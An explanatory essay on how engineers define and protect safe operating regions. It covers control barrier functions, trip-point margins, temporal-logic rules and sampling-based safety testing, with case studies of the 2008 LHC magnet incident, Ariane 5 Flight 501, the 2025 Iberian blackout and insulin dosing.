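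An engineer can also test only the system's current state instead of computing the whole set. This requires a *backup manoeuvre*, a rescue action chosen in advance. The computer simulates the manoeuvre from the current state and checks that the system stays within its limits and ends somewhere already known to be safe. If the carriage's backup manoeuvre is full braking, it passes the test at 90 m and 4 m/s, because it stops at 94 m, but fails at 95 m and 6 m/s. The simulation follows a single path, so it remains practical for systems with many variables.

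Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic recovery system detected that it was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. When a manoeuvre has to end in a state that the aircraft can maintain, engineers may choose a holding circle, because a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

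A state passes a backup test only if the test's own manoeuvre can rescue it. If the carriage's backup were gentle braking at 1 m/s², the test would reject any speed above 3.16 m/s at 95 m, although full braking could stop the carriage in time from 4.47 m/s. A computer also checks the simulated path only at separate moments and could miss a brief breach between them. Long manoeuvres are harder to predict accurately, so a rescue that takes a minute is less certain than one that takes two seconds.

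### Correcting a command with a barrier function

Once an engineer has found a safe set, a *safety filter* can keep the system inside it. A driver or an automatic controller sends a command, and the filter either passes it on or replaces it.

The simplest filter does nothing until the system reaches the boundary. Suppose the carriage is at 90 m and 4 m/s, and the driver requests an acceleration of +1 m/s². This filter would let the carriage speed up for 0.9 seconds, to 94 m and 4.9 m/s, before applying the brakes fully. Wang and colleagues note that such filters interfere least in principle, but can switch rapidly on and off when the driver keeps pushing towards the boundary.

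A filter based on a *control barrier function* starts earlier and acts more gently. The function is h, the carriage's reserve, and the filter accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive number that the designer picks. With α = 0.5 per second, a reserve of 6 m may shrink at up to 3 m/s, and a reserve of 1 m at up to 0.5 m/s. At zero reserve it may not shrink at all, which is Nagumo's condition. The reserve after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−0.5t), so it can get close to zero but never becomes negative.

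At 90 m and 4 m/s, the filter works as follows:

1. It calculates the reserve: h = 100 − 90 − 4²/4 = 6 m.
2. It finds the fastest permitted change in the reserve: −0.5 × 6 = −3 m/s.
3. It works out how acceleration affects the reserve: dh/dt = −4 − 2a.
4. It tests the request. With a = +1, dh/dt is −6 m/s, so the reserve would shrink twice as fast as the filter allows.
5. It solves −4 − 2a ≥ −3, which gives a ≤ −0.5.
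6. It sends the permitted acceleration closest to the request, −0.5 m/s².

The carriage brakes lightly even though the driver asked to speed up. In general, the filter allows any acceleration up to h/v − 2. This limit is at least −2 as long as the reserve is not negative, so the brakes can always brake as hard as the filter requires. When a system has several motors and several limits, the computer solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the permitted combination of motor commands closest to the requested one.

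The choice of α affects the ride but not the safe set. With α = 2, the filter would allow acceleration of up to 4 m/s² at 90 m and 4 m/s, so it would leave the driver's request unchanged and have to brake harder later.

Earlier methods, known as barrier certificates, in effect required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, not only at its boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a survey of the theory, calls this stronger than necessary because it prevents the system from ever moving closer to the boundary. The carriage could never use any of its reserve, so it would have to brake fully as soon as it moved, even with 99 m of clear track ahead.

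### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies to a real carriage only if the carriage behaves like the one in the equations. If wet rails reduce the braking to 1.5 m/s², a carriage at 95 m and 4.47 m/s, on the boundary of the calculated safe set, will reach the end of the track at 2.2 m/s even though its filter is working perfectly. Engineers who know that the brakes could be this weak can use 1.5 m/s² in the calculation, which lowers the highest safe speed at 95 m to 3.87 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues call a set *robustly* invariant if the system stays inside it under every variation that the model allows, so the guarantee does not cover variations that the engineers left out of the model.

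The filter also needs accurate, up-to-date measurements of the state. It calculates the reserve from the carriage's measured position and speed, so sensor errors or delays make the result wrong for the carriage's actual position and speed.

The motors and brakes also have to be strong enough for every command that the filter may send. Suppose an engineer leaves speed out of the function and uses h = 100 − p. With α = 0.5, the barrier condition becomes v ≤ 0.5 × (100 − p), a speed limit that falls towards the end of the track. At 60 m, the limit is 20 m/s. A carriage moving at that speed would have to brake at 10 m/s² to stay within the limit, five times as hard as it can. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) deals with this problem by adding conditions, each of which removes more states, until the available commands can keep the system within the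 states that remain.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the carriage may hit someone standing at 50 m, because h contains nothing about people.

### When the path matters

The limits on the carriage apply to one state at a time, so a photograph of the carriage and a reading of its speed are enough to tell whether it is breaking a limit. Other limits depend on how a system reached its present state or how long it has been there.

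A transistor's pulse ratings are limits on duration. At 60 V and 5 A (300 W), the junction of the constructed transistor would eventually reach 325 °C, far above its limit of 175 °C, but heating takes time. Suppose the junction warms with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, which means that it covers about 63 per cent of the remaining distance to its final temperature every 10 milliseconds. Starting at 25 °C, its temperature after t milliseconds is

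T = 25 + 300 · (1 − e^(−t/10)),

which reaches 175 °C after 6.9 milliseconds. A pulse of 5 milliseconds is harmless, and one of 10 milliseconds exceeds the limit at the same voltage and current. A real device has several layers that warm at different speeds, so its temperature follows a more complicated formula.

Limits on the rate of change are common in equipment with thick walls. If an operator heats a thick steel vessel quickly, the inner surface expands before the outer one, and the wall can crack at a temperature it could have reached safely if heated slowly. Other rules set the order of steps. The operator of a gas boiler has to blow any unburnt gas out of the furnace before lighting the burner, because lighting the burner first can cause an explosion. Wear also accumulates even when every load is within its limit. A metal bracket that bends slightly each time a machine starts may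 last for thousands of starts and then break on an ordinary one.

At the Large Hadron Collider, Sakharov writes the requirement as two conditions. During an operation that lasts from t₁ to t₂,

X(t) ∈ Ω_safe for every t from t₁ to t₂, and Γ ∈ G_adm.

X(t) is the machine's state at time t, Γ is its path through the state space, and G_adm is the set of admissible paths. The condition on X(t) excludes any path that leaves the safe region, such as the transistor's straight line between two permitted states. The condition on Γ can exclude even a path that stays inside the region throughout.

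Sakharov's example is the start-up of the superconducting magnets, whose wires carry current without resistance when cold enough. The operators raise the current to nearly 12,000 amperes, at which each main bending magnet stores about 7 megajoules. The magnets are safe at both a low current and the operating current. The increase between them is allowed only if the current changes in a permitted way and the cooling, power interlocks, access restrictions and the system that detects a loss of superconductivity all remain in order throughout. Similar rules apply to injecting a beam, cooling the machine down or opening a detector.

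Sakharov's formula is schematic and gives no general method for deciding which paths belong to G_adm. The collider's staff have to write the rules for each operation, which requires a precise way to express timing and order.

*Temporal logic* is a notation for such rules. Suppose the temperature T of a chemical vessel may exceed 180 °C, but must return within 30 seconds whenever it does. In temporal logic the rule is

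□ ( T > 180 → ◇≤30 ( T ≤ 180 ) ).

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with its subscript means "at some moment within the next 30 seconds". *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) uses the letters G and F for the square and the diamond, and gives each a start and end time. An engineer can then require, for instance, that a quantity stay above some level from the 15th second to the 60th.

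*Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) defines "always" as "never not". Under this definition, the vessel breaches its rule only if the temperature stays above 180 °C for more than 30 seconds without a break. The rule allows the vessel to spend 29 seconds at 200 °C, dip briefly to 179 °C and heat up again, over and over. The engineer has written the wrong rule if the harm comes from the total time spent hot.

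A ventilator, which helps a patient breathe, needs a second rule for a similar reason in *Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications* (Lepri, Ölveczky and Ábrahám, 2010). One possible rule is that whenever the ventilator stops, it must restart within 5 seconds. That rule alone would allow repeated pauses with hardly a breath between them, so another rule makes the ventilator run for at least two minutes between pauses.

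### Turning a path rule back into a region

An engineer can often replace a rule about the path with an ordinary limit by adding a variable to the state. For the vessel, the variable is a timer c that starts when the temperature rises above 180 °C and resets to zero when the temperature falls back. The rule then becomes c ≤ 30, which anyone can check by reading the thermometer and the timer.

Lepri and colleagues use this method to check designs by computer. They add a clock that measures how long the oldest unanswered request has been waiting. Software that cannot handle deadlines then only has to check that the clock never exceeds its limit. They prove that this translation from a deadline to a clock limit is correct for the kind of rule in the vessel example, under certain conditions on how the model treats time.

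The enlarged state space has its own doomed states. Suppose that full cooling lowers the vessel's temperature by 0.5 °C per second. At 190 °C the vessel needs 20 seconds to get back to 180 °C. If the timer is at 5 seconds, it will return in time. If the timer is at 15 seconds, a breach is unavoidable, although the vessel still has 15 seconds before it breaks the rule. Above 180 °C, the safe set is

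c + 2 · (T − 180) ≤ 30,

and it plays the same part as v²/4 ≤ 100 − p does for the carriage. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems* (2025) has a comparable case, in which a building's heating must bring the temperature back to between 20 and 25 °C within five minutes. Two temperature records are identical until the 13th minute. In one of them the heating can still meet the deadline at that point, and in the other no heater setting can, so a monitor can raise the alarm before the deadline passes.

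The same method works for the other examples.

| Rule about the path | Variable to add | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| A pulse at 60 V and 5 A may last at most 6.9 milliseconds | Junction temperature | At most 175 °C |
| The vessel may stay above 180 °C for at most 30 seconds | Timer | At most 30 seconds |
| The operator must clear the furnace before lighting the burner | A yes-or-no record of whether the furnace is clear | No flame while the record is "no" |
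| The bracket may go through at most 10,000 starts | Counter | At most 10,000 |

The added variable has to reflect everything about the past that still matters. For the transistor, junction temperature does this because it includes the heat left over from every earlier pulse, but a timer that restarts with each pulse does not. After a 5-millisecond pulse at 300 W, the junction is at 143 °C, and 5 milliseconds later it has cooled only to 97 °C. A second pulse of the same length then takes it to 186 °C, above the limit, even though each pulse is shorter than 6.9 milliseconds. Similarly, a count of starts is enough for the bracket only if all starts do about the same damage. If cold starts do more, the counter has to give them more weight.

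The method works best when the new variable can be updated from its last value and what is happening now, as a timer, a temperature or a running total can. A limit on average power over the past hour is harder to fit in, because the computer has to store each reading until it drops out of the average. At one reading a minute, that is about 60 numbers. In principle, engineers could add the system's entire history to its state, which would turn every rule with a definite moment of breach into a region, but the state space would be far too large to search. Even one extra variable with 100 grid values makes a reachability calculation 100 times larger.

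Some variables are also hard to observe. Engineers have to estimate the depth of a hidden crack, for example, from the loads the part has carried, so a limit on crack depth is only as reliable as that estimate.

A timer or counter cannot enforce a rule that has no deadline. If the vessel must return to 180 °C "eventually", it can never be said to have broken the rule, because it might still return later. Computer scientists use "safety property" only for rules that a system breaks at a definite moment. Adding a deadline makes the rule enforceable, but someone then has to justify the length of time chosen.

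Wear and fuel raise a different difficulty because operation can only add wear and use up fuel. A machine that has to keep running will eventually reach a limit, so its safe set is empty unless it can stop or someone can repair it. The controller has to reserve enough fuel and wear allowance to complete the shutdown.

Hobbs and colleagues consider this question for a spacecraft that must stay a minimum distance from another one and must not use more fuel than it has. They include the remaining fuel in the state, and it falls at a rate that depends on how hard the thrusters fire. If the spacecraft always needed thrust to keep its distance, it would eventually run out of fuel, but it can follow some elliptical paths around the other spacecraft without using its thrusters. A state is safe if the spacecraft has enough fuel to reach one of these paths without coming too close to the other spacecraft.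 It can then stay within both limits even with an empty tank.

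## How much margin should the limits leave?

According to the formula, the carriage can brake at the last possible moment and stop at the 100 m mark. Real brakes and speedometers never match the formula exactly, so engineers set operating limits some distance inside the point where harm begins. This distance, the *margin*, has to cover measurement errors, the delay before protection acts, any further change after it acts, and errors in the engineers' estimate of where harm begins.

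### Setting a trip point

In a hypothetical chemical reactor, heat begins to damage the lining at 200 °C. A protective device shuts off the feed of chemicals when a temperature sensor reads a chosen value, the *trip point*. The sensor may be wrong by up to 3 °C. In the fastest fault the engineers consider credible, the temperature rises by 2 °C a second, and the feed takes 4 seconds to stop. The chemicals already in the vessel then keep reacting and add another 5 °C.

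The engineers work back from the damage:

200 − 3 − (2 × 4) − 5 = 184.

The trip point must be 184 °C or lower. If the sensor reads 3 °C too low, the reactor is really at 187 °C when the device trips. It reaches 195 °C by the time the feed stops and peaks at 200 °C.

Half of the 16 °C margin comes from the delay, which the engineers can shorten without changing the reactor. If the feed stopped in 2 seconds, the trip point could be 188 °C. Detecting the fault earlier has the same effect. Sakharov describes a monitor at the LHC that responds to a sudden change in a magnet's current in about 20 microseconds. It can trigger the beam's removal from the ring before the beam has moved far, whereas the beam-loss monitors can respond only once particles are escaping.

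The calculation treats 200 °C as the exact temperature at which damage begins. If damage might begin anywhere between 196 and 204 °C, the engineers should start from 196, which lowers the trip point to 180 °C. This part of the margin is often the hardest to size, because a laboratory has to damage something to find out where damage begins, whereas it can check a sensor against a better one.

An alarm below the trip point gives the operators a chance to avoid a shutdown. Suppose slower faults, such as a partly blocked cooling pipe, raise the temperature by 3 °C a minute, and an operator needs two minutes to notice the alarm and open a reserve cooling valve. The alarm then has to sound 6 °C below the trip point. In normal operation, the controller is set to 170 °C and keeps the temperature within 4 °C of that about 95 per cent of the time.

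| Sensor reading | Level | Reason for the gap above it |
|---|---|---|
| 166 to 174 °C | Normal range | 4 °C, so that ordinary swings rarely set off the alarm |
| 178 °C | Alarm | 6 °C, to give an operator two minutes in a slow fault |
| 184 °C | Trip | 16 °C, for sensor error, delay and residual heat in a fast fault |
| 200 °C | Damage begins | |

The alarm does not help in the fast fault, which takes the reactor from 178 to 184 °C in three seconds. The 6 °C gap also depends on the alarm and the trip using the same sensor, so that any error shifts both equally. With two sensors, the alarm's could read 3 °C too low and the trip's 3 °C too high. Both would then act at a true temperature of 181 °C, leaving the operator no time to respond. But if a shared sensor fails, the plant loses both the alarm and the trip.

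### Adding up the errors

Suppose a closer look at the reactor's instrument reveals three sources of error: up to 3 °C from the sensing element, 2 °C from the electronics that amplify its signal, and 1 °C from drift since the last calibration. If all three push the reading the same way, the total is 6 °C, and the trip point has to be 181 °C. Engineers often use the *root-sum-square* instead:

√(3² + 2² + 1²) = √14 ≈ 3.7 °C.

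This allows a trip point of 183.3 °C. The formula works because the variances of independent errors add, and variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures an error's typical size. Three unrelated errors will rarely all be near their extremes in the same direction.

The error can still exceed 3.7 °C, however. If each of the three figures covers 95 per cent of cases and the errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), then 3.7 °C also covers 95 per cent of cases. The instrument will read at least 6 °C too low in about one case in 1,200.

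If the errors have a common cause, the root-sum-square is too small. For example, a hot instrument room might push the sensing element and the electronics in the same direction. The usual remedy is to add those two errors before squaring, which gives √(5² + 1²), or 5.1 °C. An error that always has the same sign also needs a full correction. NRC describes monitors in boiling-water reactors that measure average power and may not adequately register a local peak, so the plant adjusts their readings or trip settings.

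The method applies only to errors, so the delay and the residual heat don't belong under the square root. An engineer who put them there would get √(3² + 8² + 5²), or 9.9 °C, and might set the trip at 190 °C. In the fast fault, the temperature rises by 13 °C after every trip, so the reactor would reach 203 °C even with a perfect sensor.

The published method for nuclear plants separates the two steps. In a recommended practice, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2000) explains that an accident analysis first establishes *analytical limits* for the critical quantities. Engineers then place the trip setting, or *setpoint*, inside the analytical limit to allow for instrument error. For the invented reactor, the analysis would account for the delay and the residual heat and give an analytical limit of 187 °C. Subtracting the original sensor error of 3 °C gives the same setpoint as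 before, 184 °C.

For the second step, *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Control and Protection Systems* (Tuley and Miller, 1986) describes the root-sum-square approach used by Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, with an adjustment for errors that depend on each other. The current federal guidance is the fourth revision of NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). According to NRC's notice of the draft, the revision accepts the industry standard, ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), as one way to meet the regulations.

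Plants did not always leave such a margin. A companion standard from ISA describes setpoints that were equal to the limit in the plant's technical specifications, so any error in the wrong direction violated the licence. Others were so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried them outside it. For example, an instrument that reads no higher than 200 °C cannot trigger a trip set at 201 °C, however hot the reactor gets. ISA began a review of setpoint drift in April 1975.

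### A probability in place of a worst case

The trip calculation relies on maximum values, such as a sensor error of at most 3 °C. Many quantities have no clear maximum, and for these engineers can limit the probability of harm instead. Suppose the reactor's temperature varies normally around its mean with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the chance of exceeding 200 °C must stay below 0.1 per cent. In a normal distribution, 0.1 per cent of values are more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so the mean m must satisfy

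m + 3.09 × 2 ≤ 200,

which gives 193.8 °C or lower. The safe region is now a set of mean temperatures, and each of them carries some chance of damage. This limit is much higher than the 170 °C target because it covers only ordinary variation and makes no allowance for faults.

The required margin also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution far from the mean, where engineers have the fewest observations. Suppose a sticking valve triples the standard deviation to 6 °C 1 per cent of the time. Records of normal operation would look almost the same, but at a mean of 193.8 °C the chance of exceeding 200 °C would be about 0.25 per cent, two and a half times the permitted value.

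A figure of 0.1 per cent is ambiguous unless we know what it is a percentage of. The table is for a reactor that runs all year, makes 200 batches a year and lasts 20 years, with each hour or batch assumed to be independent of the others.

| The limit is 0.1 per cent per | Chance of exceeding 200 °C in a year | Chance in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 99.98 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |
| Batch | 18 per cent | 98 per cent |
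| 20-year lifetime | 0.005 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

The normal distribution in the example describes the temperature at a randomly chosen moment, so its 0.1 per cent is a share of time, which comes to almost nine hours a year above 200 °C. Those hours could be one long overheating or about 31,500 separate one-second ones, and the damage might be very different. Engineers who want a probability per batch also need to know how quickly the temperature fluctuates. Different fields disagree about whether any of these probabilities is low enough.

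### How much can testing prove?

Engineers often estimate such probabilities by simulating the plant many times with slightly different inputs. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, argue that simulations can show only that a state is probably safe. Engineers usually call a state safe if the computer code's outputs all stay within limits when every input is set to its average value. Pál and Makai require the outputs to stay within limits for every possible value of the inputs. Nobody can run every combination, so even if every run stays within limits, there is still some probability that the state is unsafe.

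The number of successful runs determines how strong a claim the engineers can make. If only a share γ of all possible runs would succeed, the chance of N successes in a row would be γ^N. After N successes and no failures, the confidence that the true share is larger than γ is therefore

1 − γ^N.

It takes 59 successful runs, with no failures, to be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of possible runs would succeed. Raising that success rate to 99 per cent takes 299 runs, or about 470 if one of them fails. No number of runs can show that every possible run would succeed (γ = 1), because the confidence gained from N successful runs, 1 − γ^N, is then always zero.

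Pál and Makai also warn against testing each output separately. If 95 per cent of runs satisfy the temperature limit and 95 per cent satisfy the pressure limit, as few as 90 per cent may satisfy both, because the failures can occur in different runs.

The older alternative is to run one deliberately unfavourable case and argue that every real case is milder. This needs far fewer runs, but engineers have to know in advance which case is worst, and that may be impossible in a complicated plant. For instance, a large leak in a cooling pipe may trip the reactor at once, while a small one goes unnoticed for longer and does more damage. Pál and Makai add that two approximations may each be conservative when used alone but not when combined.

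In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) apply similar statistics to a whole region. They consider systems such as automated vehicles, whose control software the tester can't inspect. They point out that a failure rate alone doesn't identify which states lead to failure. They therefore look for an invariant set but permit a small share of exceptions, because they think absolute safety has very little practical value when the evidence comes from tests.

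Their method divides the region into small cells of a chosen size, δ. The region is *almost safe* if the system would leave it from at most a share ε of the cells. The tester starts the system from randomly chosen cells and records what happens. If N runs produce no collision or other unacceptable event, the tester can call the region almost safe with a confidence of at least 1 − β, where

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

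This is Pál and Makai's formula rearranged, with 1 − ε in place of γ. For ε = 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, it again gives 299 runs. For one cell in a thousand it gives 2,995, and for one in a million about three million, which is why testers do most of this work in simulators. When runs fail, the algorithm of Weng and colleagues removes states from the region and keeps sampling. They prove that the probability of finding the largest safe set tends to one as the number of runs grows, and they test the method on a mobile robot that uses a control barrier function to avoid collisions.

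ε is a share of cells, not of operating time. Suppose a warehouse robot fails only in one narrow doorway, which covers 0.5 per cent of the cells. The region passes with ε = 1 per cent, although the robot may go through that doorway every few minutes. To turn ε into a failure rate, the tester needs to know how often the robot visits each cell. The result also applies only to the software tested, because the proof assumes that the control rule stays the same.

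### The 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider

Sampling cannot cover an event the engineers left out of the model. The LHC's magnets operate in liquid helium at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, inside long vessels insulated by a vacuum. Helium that leaks into the vacuum warms and expands, so the vessels have spring-loaded discs that open to relieve the pressure. In the earlier risk analysis, the "maximum credible incident" was the largest leak the analysts thought believable.

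On 19 September 2008, engineers were testing one sector of the ring by raising its current, with no beam in the machine. At about 9,000 amperes, the connection between two magnets developed a resistance. According to CERN (2008), the voltage across it reached 1 volt in less than a second, producing 9 kilowatts of heat. The power supply switched off and the circuit began to discharge, as the designers intended, but within a second an electrical arc had punctured the helium enclosure. The discs opened but could not keep the pressure below the nominal 0.15 megapascals, about one and a half times atmospheric pressure. The force tore magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor.

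CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) lists 53 magnets that had to come out of the tunnel for cleaning or repair. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) calls the damage from the incident the most severe that any accelerator has suffered. CERN stated in October 2008 that the safety systems had "performed as expected" and that nobody had been at risk. The pressure-relief discs opened, but their designers had sized them for smaller leaks.

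Chorowski reports in *Update of the cryogenic risk analysis following the 19 September 2008 incident* that the helium flow into the vacuum was about ten times that of the maximum credible incident, the previous worst case. An ordinary margin would have made little difference, because relief discs sized for 50 per cent more than that could have handled only about 15 per cent of the actual flow.

CERN revised the worst case to a break in all three helium lines at a connection, with a peak flow of 40 kilograms a second, according to *LHC* (2009), a status report on the collider. It planned to enlarge the total area of the relief openings 40-fold, enough for twice the flow of 2008. From these figures, it seems that about 20 kilograms a second escaped in 2008 and that the old analysis had allowed for about 2. The work took time because engineers could fit the new valves only to sectors they had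 warmed up. In 2009, four of the eight sectors had the valves. The other four had a partial measure that could not handle the full new worst case, and were due to get the valves in 2010.

Larger openings limit the damage from a leak, but CERN also looked for ways to detect a bad connection before it failed. Temperature records from a few days before the accident showed a significant anomaly in the same sector at 7,000 amperes, which staff noticed only afterwards. The arc destroyed the connection that failed, so no one will ever know its exact defect. More sensitive measurements in other sectors found two connections, both inside magnets, with resistances far outside the expected range. Both magnets had passed tests at full performance, so the tests had not revealed how much margin was left. CERN decided to monitor the connections throughout the machine, which required about 160 km of new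 cable.

### The cost of too much margin

Widening every margin, as engineers may want to do after an accident like this, reduces output. Suppose the reaction in the invented reactor speeds up by about 7 per cent for each degree, so its rate doubles every 10 °C. Lowering the target and all the limits by 10 °C would then halve the output. Adding the three instrument errors instead of taking their root-sum-square widens the margin by 2.3 °C, which alone would reduce output by about 15 per cent. That is a large loss for protection against a one-in-1,200 coincidence if the errors really are independent, but it may be justified if they share a cause.

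The company could keep the target at 170 °C and lower only the alarm and the trip, but ordinary variation would set them off. With a standard deviation of 2 °C and one independent reading a minute, an alarm at 178 °C would sound falsely about once every three weeks. At 174 °C it would sound about 33 times a day. Unnecessary trips are worse than false alarms, because each one stops production and puts the vessel through another cycle of cooling and heating. Sakharov distinguishes these *spurious actions* from dangerous failures, in which the protection doesn't work when it is needed, and a design has to limit both.

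Adding sensors can reduce both false trips and missed faults. Suppose each sensor has a 5 per cent chance per year of causing a false trip. With three sensors, any of which can trip the reactor, the chance rises to 14 per cent. If two of the three must agree, it falls to 0.7 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to missed faults, provided that the sensors fail independently. If all three share a power supply, a single power failure can disable them all.

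Some extra margin also saves operating time. At the LHC, stray particles can warm a magnet until it stops being superconducting, which interrupts the run without doing permanent damage. Sakharov notes that the beam losses that cause this can be orders of magnitude smaller than those that damage equipment. Removing the beam at the lower threshold ends the run, but the warming magnet would have ended it anyway, and recovery would have taken longer.

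People are also more tempted to ignore wide margins. Operators who hear 33 false alarms a day may stop responding, and a manager losing output has a reason to ask for a higher trip point. Suppose the plant raises the trip to 190 °C and runs at 186 °C for a year without damage to the lining. This shows only that the fast fault didn't occur, but everyone may conclude that the old limit was too cautious. If the fault had occurred, the reactor could have reached 206 °C. When the plant's records list what each of the 16 degrees is for, anyone who wants a higher trip point can see that it requires a better sensor or a faster valve.

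## How does the safe region change with the system and its surroundings?

The trip point of 184 °C is right only for a reactor with that sensor, valve and chemistry. If the valve took 8 seconds to stop the feed instead of 4, the trip point would be 176 °C, so a reading of 180 °C would be acceptable with the faster valve but too high with the slower one.

A limit can therefore depend on things that are not part of the system's state. Write w for these things, which might be the speed of a valve, a patient's response to insulin or the curve of a road. The region becomes

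R(w) = { x : c_i(x, w) ≤ 0 for every i from 1 to N }.

When engineers reuse a component or a number in a new setting, the safe region may change, or the system may enter states it never reached in the old one. Entering such states destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket.

### Old software on a new rocket

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number that grew too large for the software to store.

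The number came from the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends them to the main computer. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. One part of that software aligned the sensors before launch. It calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

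On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias stayed well within that range. Ariane 5 had the same limit, but it followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so its bias exceeded the limit. As an invented example, a bias that reached 10,000 on Ariane 4 might have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5 in the same time.

The alignment calculation served no purpose after lift-off. It was set to keep running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had allowed Ariane 4's launch team to restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. The calculation failed about 10 seconds before it would have stopped by itself.

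Engineers had looked for conversions that might overflow, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload and because they believed these variables either could not physically grow too large or had a large margin of safety. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this. Horizontal bias, one of the three, had that margin on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

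The overflow alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required the unit to shut down after any software error so that an identical backup could take over, which is sensible for a random hardware fault because it is unlikely to strike both units at once. But the backup was running the same software on the same trajectory, and it had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

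The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit in environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but never with simulated data from the rocket's flight path, which would have exposed the fault. The specification also omitted the restriction on horizontal velocity. The Inquiry Board wanted it to be mandatory to declare such restrictions for every mission-critical device. It also recommended that engineers identify every hidden assumption in the code about the values it would receive. With such a list, anyone who reuses a component can compare its limits with the new system's path.

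### 435 kilovolts in Spain, 420 in Portugal

Operators of high-voltage electricity grids must keep the voltage within a permitted range, which can differ between countries that share a network. On lines with a nominal voltage of 400 kV, the upper limit in April 2025 was 435 kV in Spain and 420 kV in Portugal, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation from the association of European grid operators. A reading of 430 kV would therefore have been within the upper limit in Spain but above it in Portugal.

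ENTSO-E adds that the higher Spanish values may occur "on occasion", and Spain's regulator confirmed this. The trade publication Digital Substation traces the 435 kV figure to a 1998 Spanish grid code and gives 420 kV as the top of the European guideline's range.

The difference mattered on 28 April 2025, when the grids of both countries collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Protective devices disconnect generators from the grid when the voltage gets too high. Spanish rules let generators disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, a summary from the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ. The grid could therefore be at its highest permitted voltage with a margin of only 5 kV, or none, before generators disconnected. With an upper limit of 420 kV, the same generator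 settings would have left 15 to 20 kV.

Whether the grid's 435 kV limit is safe depends on the settings of other companies' equipment. If every generator had to stay connected up to 450 kV, for example, the margin would have been 15 kV.

Losing a generator can raise the voltage because many generators absorb *reactive power*, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Too much of it on the lines raises the voltage. When a generator disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect. As with the hot spot in the power transistor, each step makes the next more likely. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW followed in Badajoz, and one second after that, another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current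 connections to France and Morocco.

Some measures that protect against other problems made the high voltage harder to control. Earlier that day, operators had damped oscillations in the grid with measures that also reduced the load on transmission lines. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, though at that stage it remained within the permitted range. During the collapse, automatic systems disconnected customers, the standard defence when generation falls short. This could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage, and it took even more load off the lines.

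ENTSO-E treats the small margin as one of several causes and names no single root cause. Many wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional generators gave less support than the rules required. Operators also had to manually connect *shunt reactors*, which are coils that absorb reactive power. About 58 per cent of that capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. A limit of 420 kV would therefore not necessarily have prevented the blackout. Portugal had a stricter limit, and no generators disconnected there until 12:33:18, but its grid was connected to Spain's and collapsed with it.

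### The same glucose reading in two patients

An artificial pancreas is a device for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor measures glucose, and a controller sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, and too little damages tissue over time.

A glucose reading does not show how much further the glucose will fall. Some of the insulin from earlier doses, the *insulin on board*, has yet to act, and its effect differs between people. In a simplified model that ignores food and the body's own production of glucose, a patient with a reading of G and I units of insulin on board will end up at G − s·I, where s is the drop that one unit causes. If glucose must stay at 70 milligrams per decilitre or higher, the safe region is

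s · I ≤ G − 70.

Suppose two patients both have a glucose reading of 100 and one unit of insulin on board. If s is 30 for the first patient, her glucose will settle at 70, exactly on the limit. If s is 60 for the second, his will fall to 40, and people may be unable to function below that level. He would have been safe only with half a unit or less on board.

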